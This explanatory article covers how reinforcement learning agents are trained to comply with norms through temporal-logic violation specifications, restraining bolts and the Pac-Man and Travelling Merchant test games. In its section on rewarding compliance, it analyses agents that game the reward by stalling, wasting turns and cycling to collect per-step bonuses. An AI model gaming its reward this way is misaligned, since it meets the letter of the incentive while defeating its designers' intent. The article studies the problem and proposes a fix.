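# How deep reinforcement learning agents learn to comply with norms

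## What is a norm, and how does a deep reinforcement learning agent learn?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control an agent, such as a robot or the player in a video game. The agent tries out actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The reward usually measures only success at a task, so an agent can become very good at the task while breaking rules that people expect it to follow. Researchers who study norm compliance look for ways to train agents to do the task well within the rules.

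The arcade game Pac-Man gives a simple example. The player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating a special pellet. In the version used in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, eating a ghost earns 200 points and eating an ordinary pellet earns 10. An agent trained only to maximise its score ate an average of 3.71 ghosts per game, out of a possible four. The researchers then added a rule against eating ghosts, with a punishment for each breach. This rule is a useful test because breaking it earns points. The new agent ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games, and its average score fell from 1490 to 869.

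### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do. An agent can break a norm that requires or forbids something. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) distinguishes legal norms such as traffic law, social norms such as queuing, and ethical norms such as fairness in decisions. Some norms are written down. Others emerge from repeated interactions between people and vary with culture and situation.

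In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, O(a) means that a is obligatory. F(a) means that a is prohibited, which is equivalent to O(not a). Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni distinguish two kinds of permission in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, while a strong permission is an explicit exception to a norm that would otherwise apply.

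Most norms hold only under some condition. O(a|b) means "a is obligatory when b", so O(stop|red light) means that a driver must stop at a red light. An agent violates O(a|b) whenever b is true and a is not. A driver who continues through a green light does not violate the norm, because it is not in force there.

An agent cannot violate a permission. A Pac-Man that may eat blue ghosts but leaves them alone has done nothing wrong, so a permission shows up in an experiment only when it cancels a violation of another norm. Whether it does so depends on how one interprets the permission. Suppose that a is obligatory in general, but the agent has permission to omit a when b holds. On one reading that Alcaraz describes, doing a remains the ideal, and omitting it counts as one violation despite the permission. On the other, b creates a true exception, so omitting a is not a violation. Neufeld and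 her co-authors take the second view. Two experiments that differ on this point can produce different violation counts for identical behaviour.

All of these norms regulate behaviour. Legal and social systems also contain constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as theft unless the person is the manager. To obey a ban on theft, an agent needs a definition like this to connect the ban with the events it can observe.

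Shielding is one of the methods engineers already had for keeping reinforcement learning agents within safety limits. It identifies actions that carry a high risk of breaking a safety requirement and withholds them from the agent. But a norm describes ideal behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour, according to *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024). Another norm can override it, and a breach can create new duties. For example, a borrower who misses the return date still ought to return the book, and perhaps ought to pay a fine as well. A method that only tries to prevent the breach offers no guidance after it happens.

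The difference can also be shown formally. Safety researchers often state requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for claims about what is true next, always or eventually. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved that no formula in this language can represent an obligation. Suppose that one did, and was true of exactly those courses of action that comply. Its negation would then represent "not obligatory", which is a permission. Since nobody can violate a permission, every course of action complies with it, including those that comply with the obligation. The formula and its negation would then both be true of the same behaviour, which is a contradiction. The logic can still describe the behaviour that complies with a norm, and the same paper shows that this lets safety methods handle many norms, though they have difficulty with duties that arise after a breach.

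### Learning from reward

The mathematical setting for the learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In a small example of Alcaraz's, one action in state 1 has a 5 per cent chance of moving the agent to state 2 and a 95 per cent chance of leaving it in place. Another action can take the agent to state 0, a step that earns 5 points.

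"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Norms often depend on the past. For example, whether an agent owes somebody a book depends on whether it borrowed one. The designer must then include the relevant history in the state. Norms also refer to facts, such as "at a red light", and a labelled Markov decision process includes a labelling function that lists the facts true in each state. In a game, the program provides this list without extra work. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that having such a list is a strong assumption for many real problems, where a separate component would have to recognise the facts, for instance in camera images.

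A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The quantity it should maximise is the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 points that arrives ten steps later is worth about 35 now. Discounting shrinks punishments in the same way, so an agent that discounts heavily gives little weight to a penalty that comes long after the act it punishes. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, whether the points come from the task or from good conduct. A norm can change the optimal policy only if it changes the rewards, the states or the available actions.

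Q-learning is a standard way to find that policy without knowing the probabilities in advance. The agent stores a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. (Here a is an action, not the content of an obligation.) After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

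The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target.

Suppose Pac-Man is next to a ghost it can eat, the stored value of eating it is 100, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. Pac-Man eats the ghost and receives 199 points, which is 200 for the ghost minus the 1 point it loses on every step. The best action in the new state has a stored value of 50. The target is 199 + 0.9 × 50 = 244, which is 144 more than the old estimate, so the new estimate is 100 + 0.1 × 144 = 114.4.

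With a punishment of 500 points for eating ghosts, the reward for the same step becomes −301 and the target −256, and the estimate falls to 64.4. If turning away loses the agent 1 point and leads to an equally good state, its target is −1 + 45 = 44. The punishment must therefore exceed 200 points to make eating the ghost the worse choice. In a real game, the two choices rarely lead to equally good states, and the right size of punishment is much harder to find.

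The agent cannot learn the value of an action that it never tries, so a common approach is to pick a random action with a small probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. An agent that learns norms from punishments therefore has to violate them in order to learn. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, list such violations during training among the drawbacks of learning without explicit norms. The violations are harmless in a simulator but would not be on a road.

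### From tables to neural networks

A tabular agent keeps its Q-values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. This works in small worlds. The Pac-Man maze described above measures only 5 by 18 squares, but its 55 food pellets, each either present or eaten, allow up to 2⁵⁵ patterns, about 36 quadrillion. Many of these can't occur because Pac-Man has to follow a connected route through the maze, but each of the rest can occur with many different ghost positions. Norms that require remembering the past add to the problem, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of norms. A table also treats every entry separately, so what the agent learns in one state doesn't help it in another that is almost identical.

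*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs one estimated value per action. Training changes the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the Q-learning target. Each change also shifts the estimates for similar states, which is the reason for using a network. An agent may therefore learn to leave ghosts alone in corridors it has never visited, but it may also fail to distinguish two situations that the norm treats differently.

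Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning with networks of this kind could diverge, meaning the estimates never settled. This happens partly because consecutive moments in a game are nearly the same and because the agent's current behavior determines what data it sees next. Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million steps in a replay memory and trained on random samples of 32 steps. This mixes old and new experience and lets the agent learn from the same step more than once. With the same network design and settings for every game, their agent outperformed earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

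Because the games in that experiment had different scoring scales, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward during training with 1 and every negative one with −1. An agent trained this way cannot tell a ghost from a pellet by its points, or a severe punishment from a mild one. A designer who wants to rank norms by the size of their punishments therefore has to keep the rewards at their original size.

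Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Its network gives a probability for each action. After a batch of experience, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it was than the agent's average expected result in that state. It then raises the probability of actions that were better and lowers the probability of those that were worse. One batch can push the policy much too far, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, divide the new probability by the old one and remove any benefit from moving this ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If an action had a probability of 10 per cent and turned out well, there is no benefit in that round from raising its probability above 12 per cent. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this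 clipping as an approximation to an older method that limited the size of each update but required more computation.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the band at 0.8 to 1.2 and −0.39 without clipping, largely because of a very low score on one task.

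Both algorithms learn from the reward, so a designer can add a punishment for violations without rewriting either. They can still behave differently under the same norm. PPO learns action probabilities, and a prohibited action usually keeps a small probability, however heavy the punishment.

### Where the subject came from

Machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically, expanded quickly after a workshop on the topic in 2006. Many of its early systems reasoned from rules. MedEthEx, for example, advised on medical dilemmas by weighing a fixed list of duties, and had learned from solved cases which duties took priority. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) objected that such systems depend on principles supplied in advance, and that most of the systems cannot act sensibly when unsure what is right.

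Their alternative treats the correct ethical standard as a hidden fact about the world that the agent can learn about as it acts. They illustrated it with a puzzle called Cake or Death. An agent gives equal odds to two hypotheses: that baking a cake for someone is right, which would be worth 1, and that killing three people is right, which would be worth 3. Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5 and killing at once 1.5, so without more information the agent would kill. But it can first ask a companion which hypothesis is true, with no penalty for asking. This raises the expected value to 2, so the agent asks. The example shows why an agent might seek moral guidance of its own accord, but the result depends on the designer, who chose the hypotheses and the numbers and provided a companion who is always right.

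In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases, got 605 hits and kept 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their account of the selection. The field grew slowly at first, but output rose from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last year they covered. The most common technique was to alter the reward, which 22 of the papers did, while 8 altered the policy. Research teams rarely shared a test environment, and they mostly compared their agents with ones that had no ethical component, so the early results provide little evidence about which method works best. The reviewers also found it hard to see what was specifically ethical about many of the tests, such as a grid with squares that the agent must not enter. An agent can pass such a test by respecting an ordinary safety constraint.

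Researchers also disagree about where the norms should come from. In the Pac-Man experiment, the designers wrote the norm down and the agent learned only to comply with it. Other agents have to learn the norms from behaviour. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assumed that most human behaviour is ethical whatever goal people are pursuing, and combined a policy derived from human behaviour with the agent's own. The designer then does not have to list every small rule. But it is hard to collect enough good demonstrations, and Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan doubt that it is easy to ensure they show ethical or lawful conduct.

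People can inspect and dispute a written norm. Scheutz and Little add that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did, even when two of them conflict, whereas an agent that has only learned patterns of behaviour cannot. Their method tries to get both benefits by extracting explicit norms from demonstrations. In a simulated supermarket, if every shopper the agent observes does the same thing in a given situation, the agent infers that the action is obligatory. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the shoppers may instead have been doing what was most efficient.

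## Which norms are hard to learn, and on what tasks are agents tested?

A flat ban such as "never eat a ghost" is about the easiest norm to give an agent, because it always applies, has no exceptions, and can be checked from a single step. Few laws or customs are that simple. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that earlier work on ethical agents mostly used small sets of obligations and prohibitions that never conflict. That work largely neglected exceptions, conflicts between norms, and duties that arise when a norm is broken. Deadlines add another difficulty, which Neufeld's dissertation does not cover but later papers address.

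### Describing a breach in temporal logic

To punish a breach, a program has to recognise it, and a missed deadline isn't visible in any single moment. Neufeld and various co-authors therefore describe breaches in linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is the record of one game or task, listing the facts that hold at each step. It is finite because the game ends. The logic adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

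- "next a" is true if a holds at the following step.
- "a until b" is true if b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that.
- "eventually a" is true if a holds now or at some later step.
- "always a" is true if a holds now and at every later step.

A driver complies with the norm O(stop|red light) if "always (if red light, then stop)" is true of the whole drive. Negating this gives "eventually (red light and not stop)", which is true if the driver has run a red light at least once. A formula of this kind is called a violation specification. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 to explain obligation through the sanction for failing to meet it.

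The table gives the formulas that Neufeld and colleagues derived this way in their 2024 paper. In each formula, b is the condition that triggers the norm and d is the deadline.

| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plain obligation: do a when b | eventually (b and not a) |
| Achievement obligation: after b, bring about a before d | eventually (b and (not a until d)) |
| Maintenance obligation: after b, keep a true until d | eventually (b and (not d until not a)) |
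| Permission to omit a when c also holds | eventually (b and c and not a) |

The last row is an exception specification, which picks out the cases in which an apparent breach should not count.

### Exceptions

Some traffic codes forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but let them turn right if it is safe. A driver who makes a safe right turn on red satisfies the violation specification, "eventually (red light and not stop)", but also satisfies the exception specification, which cancels the violation. The designer could instead write the exception into the norm, as O(stop|red light and no safe right turn). This works, but the designer then has to list every exception in advance, which Neufeld calls tedious though not impossible.

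Exceptions are hard for an agent to learn because the same action is a breach in one situation and acceptable in another that may look almost the same. An agent that learns too broad a prohibition, such as never turning right on red, still complies but gives up something the norm allows. Violation counts alone don't reveal this, so experimenters also need to record how often the agent uses the permission.

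### Deadlines

Paying rent is an achievement obligation, because the tenant can pay on any day before the due date. Keeping a seat belt fastened from take-off until the seat-belt sign turns off is a maintenance obligation, because unfastening the belt even briefly violates the obligation.

In the formula for a missed payment, "not paid until due date" is true only if the due date arrives. If the trace ends earlier, the tenant has not violated the norm. Likewise, an agent does not violate a norm if its game ends before the deadline, which matters in Pac-Man.

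Rent also comes due every month. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes an earlier formal system that could not handle recurring payments, because it recorded no violations after the tenant's first payment. A violation specification that begins with "eventually" has the opposite problem. It becomes true at the first missed payment and stays true, so it cannot register a second missed payment. Neufeld and colleagues deal with this by restarting the check after each violation.

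A deadline makes a norm harder to learn because the breach happens at one moment while its causes lie earlier. A tenant who owes rent by a due date does no harm by not paying on any one day before it. An agent punished on the due date has to work out which of its many earlier choices led to the punishment.

### Duties that follow a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when the agent breaks another norm, called the primary obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full. If the cabinet is not full, the agent ought to place an order next.

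Pairs of norms in which one applies only when the other is broken have troubled logicians for decades. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the puzzle, which four statements can illustrate: you ought to keep your promise; if you keep it, you ought not to apologise; if you break it, you ought to apologise; and you break it. The statements seem consistent, but in standard deontic logic the duty to keep the promise leads to a duty not to apologise, while the breach leads to a duty to apologise. That logic does not allow contradictory duties, so the four statements cannot all be true in it.

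Temporal logic has a different problem with them. Suppose that a designer writes a single formula demanding full compliance:

always (cabinet full) and always (if cabinet not full, then next order)

If the cabinet is always full, the second half is automatically true. If the cabinet is ever less than full, the first half is false, and so is the whole formula, whether or not the agent places an order. The designer could therefore delete the second half without changing when the formula is true. An agent trained to make the formula true has already failed once a bottle is missing, so it has no reason to place the order. In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues proved that the same redundancy arises with any primary obligation and the duty that follows its breach, provided no other norm conflicts with them.

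The designer could instead accept any breach that the agent makes up for, a standard called weak compliance. But then it is usually the primary obligation that has no effect. An agent that lets the cabinet run empty every week and reorders each time would comply just as well as one that keeps it full. This may be acceptable when the second duty is meant as compensation, like a fee. It is clearly wrong in a well-known example from the philosopher James Forrester, in which you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. Weak compliance would permit any number of murders as long as each was gentle. Neufeld uses the term sub-ideal for cases like this, where the agent should break the primary obligation only when it has no choice.

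Writing one violation specification per norm avoids both problems. For the cabinet, the specifications are "eventually (not full)" and "eventually (not full and not next order)". An agent that lets the cabinet run low and does nothing makes both true, one that lets it run low but then places an order makes only the first true, and one that keeps it full makes neither true. Counting violations therefore ranks the three agents correctly.

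A duty that applies only after the primary obligation is broken is awkward to test, because an agent that always meets the primary obligation doesn't show what it would do after breaking it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* gave an agent the duty to reach a checkpoint and forced it to move the wrong way, towards a playground. The paper then verified that the agent had acquired a new duty to return to its starting point and try again.

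### Why the formulas are not themselves norms

A violation specification describes behaviour that breaks a norm but, by the proof in the previous section, cannot express the norm itself.

The most obvious translation of "a is obligatory", "always a", fails because it implies that a is true now. As soon as the agent omits a, the description of its situation contains both a and not a. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent may do whatever it likes. Permission would also be mistranslated, as "eventually a", so permission to park somewhere would mean that you will park there at some point.

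Governatori, who works on the use of logic in law, argues more generally that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms, because it either misses part of normative reasoning or produces results that conflict with the expected legal outcome. Alechina, Dastani and Logan replied briefly in *Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* (2016). In 2018 they wrote formulas that pick out exactly the courses of action that comply, fully or weakly, in Governatori's test case.

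Neufeld thinks that the two sides mean different things by "representing" a norm. Governatori wants the norm to appear in the logic as a rule, whereas his critics accept a formula that separates compliant from non-compliant behaviour. Such a formula is enough to train an agent. Governatori's objection still matters in practice, because somebody must work out what the norms jointly require before writing the formulas, and this is most of the work for a body of law as large as a traffic code.

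### Conflicts

Norms can conflict directly or indirectly. In what Neufeld calls a direct conflict, two obligations of the form O(a|b) and O(not a|c) apply at the same time. For example, a parent driving a dying child to hospital is forbidden to speed but arguably also has a duty to speed. In an indirect conflict, neither norm forbids what the other requires, but a person can't comply with both, for example when they are due at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same hour.

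When two norms conflict and no behaviour can satisfy both, a single formula that requires both is false whatever the agent does. The formula therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer a small breach to a large one. Separate violation specifications still distinguish between the two.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective for the agent. It defines a maximally compliant policy as one that does as well as possible on every norm at once, which exists only if there are no dilemmas. Otherwise, someone has to rank the norms to determine which should give way.

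### The Travelling Merchant

Two small games have been the main tests for these difficulties. In the Travelling Merchant, the agent starts at home on one side of a map and has to reach a market on the other. On the way it can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns points for gathering resources and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else.

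Bandits attack the merchant on dangerous squares. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means handing over everything it carries. It can also try to escape, but the researchers set the chance of success to zero for simplicity. Without any norms, the best policy is to take the route with the most resources and fight whenever bandits appear.

The researchers then add norms that make this policy unacceptable:

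- The "environmentally friendly" merchant must not extract wood, except when it is carrying none. If it complies and also makes full use of the exception, it extracts wood exactly once.
- The "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous squares, but if bandits attack it there, it must unload its goods. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation of the sub-ideal kind.
- The "early" merchant must get from home to the market before sunset. This is an achievement obligation, and meeting it means taking a shorter and less profitable route.

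Neufeld and colleagues later combined the sunset deadline with the ban on dangerous squares. Every route to the market on their map crosses at least one dangerous square, so the two norms conflict. When only the ban applied, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out.

A single formula also causes problems for the pacifist norms. In the 2022 version of the game, the merchant could not leave its home area without crossing a dangerous square. Neufeld and colleagues worked out that a formula for full compliance would keep it at home forever. With the formula for weak compliance, its best route went through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one. The merchant should instead enter the dangerous area it can't avoid, hand over its goods there, and go around the other.

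### Pac-Man and its six norm bases

The Travelling Merchant is small enough for a tabular agent. For Pac-Man, Neufeld used a maze of 20 by 11 squares with 97 pellets, and a miniature built for tabular agents, with 5 by 3 squares, 11 pellets and one ghost. The 2026 experiments with deep agents use the maze of 5 by 18 squares and 55 pellets introduced earlier, with two power pellets and a blue and an orange ghost that wander at random. This maze is smaller than the 20 by 11 one, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that ghosts are easier to avoid in the larger maze.

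Pac-Man wins by eating every pellet, and winning earns 500 points. If a ghost that isn't scared catches Pac-Man, the game ends and Pac-Man loses 500 points. Each of the two power pellets scares both ghosts, so Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts per game. The maximum score is 1795: 550 points for the pellets, 500 for winning and 800 for four ghosts, minus 55 for the steps. Without eating ghosts, Pac-Man can score at most 995, so fully obeying the ban lowers the maximum score by 800 points.

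The six norm bases are built from four norms. *Vegan* forbids eating either ghost. *PermBlue* permits eating the blue one. *Hungry* is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost after the game starts and before the score reaches 100. *Penalty* obliges Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. The final column of the table gives the fewest violations possible in a game that reaches 100 points.

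| Norm base | Norms | Difficulty tested | Fewest violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | vegan | none: a plain ban | 0 |
| Vegetarian | vegan, permBlue | exception | 0 |
| Hungry | hungry | deadline | 0 |
| HungryVegan | hungry, vegan | deadline and conflict | 1 |
| HungryVegetarian | hungry, vegan, permBlue | conflict that an exception resolves | 0 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | hungry, vegan, penalty | conflict and contrary-to-duty obligation | 1 |

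For HungryVegan, the number of missed deadlines plus the number of ghosts eaten is always at least one. If Pac-Man eats a ghost before reaching 100 points, it meets the deadline but breaks the ban on eating ghosts at least once. Otherwise, it misses the deadline. An agent can keep the total at exactly one by eating no ghosts or by eating only one, before it reaches 100 points.

An agent can finish a game without violating either norm by eating only pellets and losing before its score reaches 100, because the deadline then never arrives. This affects how one reads the results, because one of the trained DQN agents averaged only about half a violation per game, which is possible only if at least half of its games ended below 100 points.

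The deadline is also tight. A step onto a new pellet gains 9 points after the one-point penalty for moving, so 12 such steps take Pac-Man past 100. By then it must have found a power pellet and caught a ghost. Pac-Man can postpone the deadline by walking back over empty squares, which loses a point per step.

HungryVegetarian removes the conflict, because Pac-Man can comply with every norm by eating the blue ghost early, but it has to tell the ghosts apart. In HungryPenaltyVegan, the conflict is also useful because it gives Pac-Man a reason to break the ban on eating ghosts. With *vegan* and *penalty* alone, a well-trained agent would hardly ever eat a ghost, so the experiment would rarely test whether it stops afterwards.

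Papers sometimes use the same name for different norms. The "vegetarian" Pac-Man in Neufeld's dissertation is allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, while the 2026 version is allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones.

### What the games isolate and what they leave out

Researchers know what the best policy in these games looks like without norms, so they can see how many points an agent gives up to follow each norm. Because compliance loses points, it is unlikely to be an accident. Researchers can also arrange the map so that a particular difficulty is certain to arise, and a program can count every violation. Critics have asked what is ethical about such tests, but Neufeld deliberately chose norms for their logical structure, not their moral content.

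Neufeld also concedes that the games are simpler than real applications and may miss practical complications. The dissertation's version of the Merchant is deterministic, so a trained agent plays the same game every time. No Pac-Man norm base contains more than three norms. Neither game, as described here, includes a maintenance obligation that ends at a deadline, although the formula for one is available. People respond to violations and adjust their own behaviour, but the ghosts move at random whatever Pac-Man does.

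The norms also refer only to facts that the game program supplies, such as whether Pac-Man has eaten a blue ghost. A driver turning right on red, by contrast, has to judge whether the turn is safe, and the law may not define "safe" in terms that a camera can measure.

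## How can a norm be turned into a reward that the agent does not game?

A violation specification separates games in which the agent broke a norm from games in which it did not. A reinforcement learning agent also needs a numerical reward after every step. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) presents a general method for turning temporal-logic formulas into such rewards. The name comes from Star Wars, in which owners attach restraining bolts to droids to limit what they can do.

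### The restraining bolt

A restraining bolt is a set of formulas, each paired with an extra reward that the agent receives for satisfying it. The agent keeps its own task and its original rewards. In one example from the 2019 paper, a robot waiter at a cocktail party earns points for deliveries. Without a bolt, it learns to bring one item to anyone by the shortest route. The bolt adds a requirement to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors.

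Software first translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them according to which facts are true at each step. For a single adult guest, five states are enough: nothing served, drink served, snack served, both served, and failed. A second drink moves the automaton to "failed", which it never leaves. "Both served" is an accepting state, meaning that the record so far satisfies the formula.

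The method then adds the automaton's current state to the agent's own state. The robot has no memory of who has had what, yet when it reaches a guest with a drink in its gripper, the right action depends on exactly that. The automaton's state supplies the missing history, so the enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. After each step, the agent receives

R′ = R + the sum of rᵢ over all formulas i whose automaton is now in an accepting state

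Here R is the reward from the task and rᵢ is the extra reward for formula i. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one, in which rewards depend on the whole history. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning therefore work without changes.

The robot doesn't have to see everything that the automaton reads. At the party, for example, only the automaton receives the guests' ages. The proof that the agent doesn't need such hidden facts assumes that they affect what happens next only through the states of the agent and the automaton. In the experiment the guests sat in known positions, so a robot could learn which seats should not get alcohol. If guests changed seats between games, it couldn't learn this.

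The method worked in simulation. With two guests, the robot learned to follow the rules after about a minute of training. In the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could also shoot at the bricks learned this within five minutes, and one that could only move the paddle took up to an hour with the same kind of bolt. The method doesn't guarantee compliance, either during training or afterwards, because a designer can write formulas that no available behaviour satisfies.

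In these experiments, each training game ended as soon as the agent satisfied the formula, so the agent could collect the full reward only once. Norms usually apply throughout a game, however, so a bolt that rewards compliance with them gives the agent rewards repeatedly.

### Why rewarding compliance fails

In the Travelling Merchant, the formula for complying with the ban on extracting wood is "always (if at tree, then not extract)". The formula is true before the merchant reaches a tree, so its automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there until the merchant breaks the ban. The merchant collects the extra reward at each of these steps, whether or not the norm is in force. Neufeld and colleagues observed in 2024 that agents trained this way prolonged their games to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

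They worked through a small example to show that choosing a better reward doesn't solve the problem. The merchant starts in a dangerous square, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. The bolt adds r points for every step without a breach. The comparison covers three policies:

- **Obey.** The merchant extracts only ore and takes it to the market. This policy is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
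- **Break the norm.** It extracts wood as well, and loses one payment of r at that step. This is worth 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall.** It stays in the dangerous square and keeps trying to escape, which never works, until after 15 attempts it has taken the maximum damage and loses 50 points. This is worth r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying the norm is better than breaking it if rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives r > 50 + 100γ⁶. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, r must be greater than 103.14.

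Obeying beats stalling if the income from the task, plus the 50-point loss avoided, outweighs the five extra payments that stalling brings:

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

At a discount factor of 0.9, the left side is 85.66 and the right side is 1.428r, so r must be below 59.99. But r must also be above 103.14, so no value works. A lower discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards and would make both conditions possible to meet (at 0.8, r must be between about 76 and 123). But the designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the task, and changing it for the norm could harm the agent's performance.

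The merchant can also gain reward by delaying, without giving up its task. If it wastes one turn on a failed escape and then obeys, its reward from the task, worth 75.37 points, arrives one step later and loses a tenth of its value, or 7.54 points. But the game also lasts one step longer, which brings one more reward, worth 0.349r. Wasting a turn therefore increases the merchant's total reward when r exceeds about 21.6.

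Neufeld and colleagues assume in their calculation that a breach loses the merchant one reward. Under a strict reading, a formula that begins with "always" stays false after a single breach, so the merchant would lose all six remaining rewards. A reward of just over 22 would then make obeying the norm better than breaking it. This is still above 21.6, so the merchant would obey but waste turns.

Rewarding the merchant with r for every step without a breach is equivalent to giving it r at every step and subtracting r whenever it breaches the norm. Only the subtraction depends on the norm. The constant reward gives the merchant a reason to prolong the game, since its choices determine how long the game lasts. In a task that never ended, the constant reward would be the same under every policy and would not affect which one is best.

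A designer could also give the reward once, at the end of the game, which the method of De Giacomo and colleagues allows. The merchant would then gain nothing by waiting. But a single breach would lose it the whole reward, and the bolt would not discourage a second breach.

According to Neufeld and colleagues, a 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang for imposing a temporal-logic formula on deep reinforcement learning agents still rewards compliance, so those agents could procrastinate in the same way.

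### Punishing violations instead

The normative restraining bolt, or NRB, keeps the automata and reverses the payments. Neufeld and colleagues pair each violation specification with a punishment, so that the agent receives

R′ = R − the sum of rᵢ over all norms i that the agent has just violated

When the agent isn't violating any norm, it receives only its ordinary reward. In the small example, obeying is now worth 75.37 points and stalling is worth −10.29, whatever the size of the punishment. Any punishment above 103.14 works, because the condition for preferring obedience to the wood is unchanged and stalling sets no upper limit.

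The 2024 version also lets formulas refer to the agent's actions, whereas the original bolt could refer only to facts about the state. A ban on extracting wood, for example, applies to the merchant's action at a tree, since the merchant is allowed to stand next to one.

An automaton can represent a norm with a deadline, such as the norm that the merchant must reach the market before sunset. It needs three states, "no duty", "duty pending" and "violated". Being at home moves it to "duty pending", and reaching the market moves it back to "no duty". If the sun sets first, it moves to "violated" and the merchant loses 50 points. Because the automaton's state is part of the agent's state, the merchant can learn to hurry only while the duty is pending. A deep agent receives the automaton's state as extra inputs to its network, one for each automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for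 the others.

A violation specification begins with "eventually", so it stays true after one breach, and its automaton would remain in the "violated" state. Depending on how the designer counted violations, the agent would then either keep losing points after it had stopped violating the norm or lose none for a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each punishment, to a state that depends on the kind of norm.

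The automaton returns to its initial state after the agent breaches a plain obligation or an obligation to achieve something by a deadline. A tenant who misses the rent is therefore punished once, and the next month's rent starts a new duty. After the punishment, this norm gives the tenant no further reason to pay the missed rent. If late payment matters, the designer has to add a separate norm for it.

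After a breach of a maintenance obligation, the automaton instead returns to the state it was in just before the breach. The obligation stays in force, and every further step in breach counts as another violation. For example, a passenger must keep a seat belt fastened from take-off until the sign goes off. If the automaton returned to its initial state, a passenger who unfastened the belt early would be punished once and could then leave it open for the rest of the flight, because the trigger, take-off, happens only once.

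The designer handles an exception by adding a reward of the same size as the punishment. The "environmentally friendly" merchant loses 100 points for extracting wood and gains 100 for extracting wood while it carries none. When the exception applies, both formulas become true at the same step, so the amounts cancel. The merchant can't gain the 100 points without also losing 100, because the formula for the exception includes the forbidden act. After training, it extracted wood exactly once.

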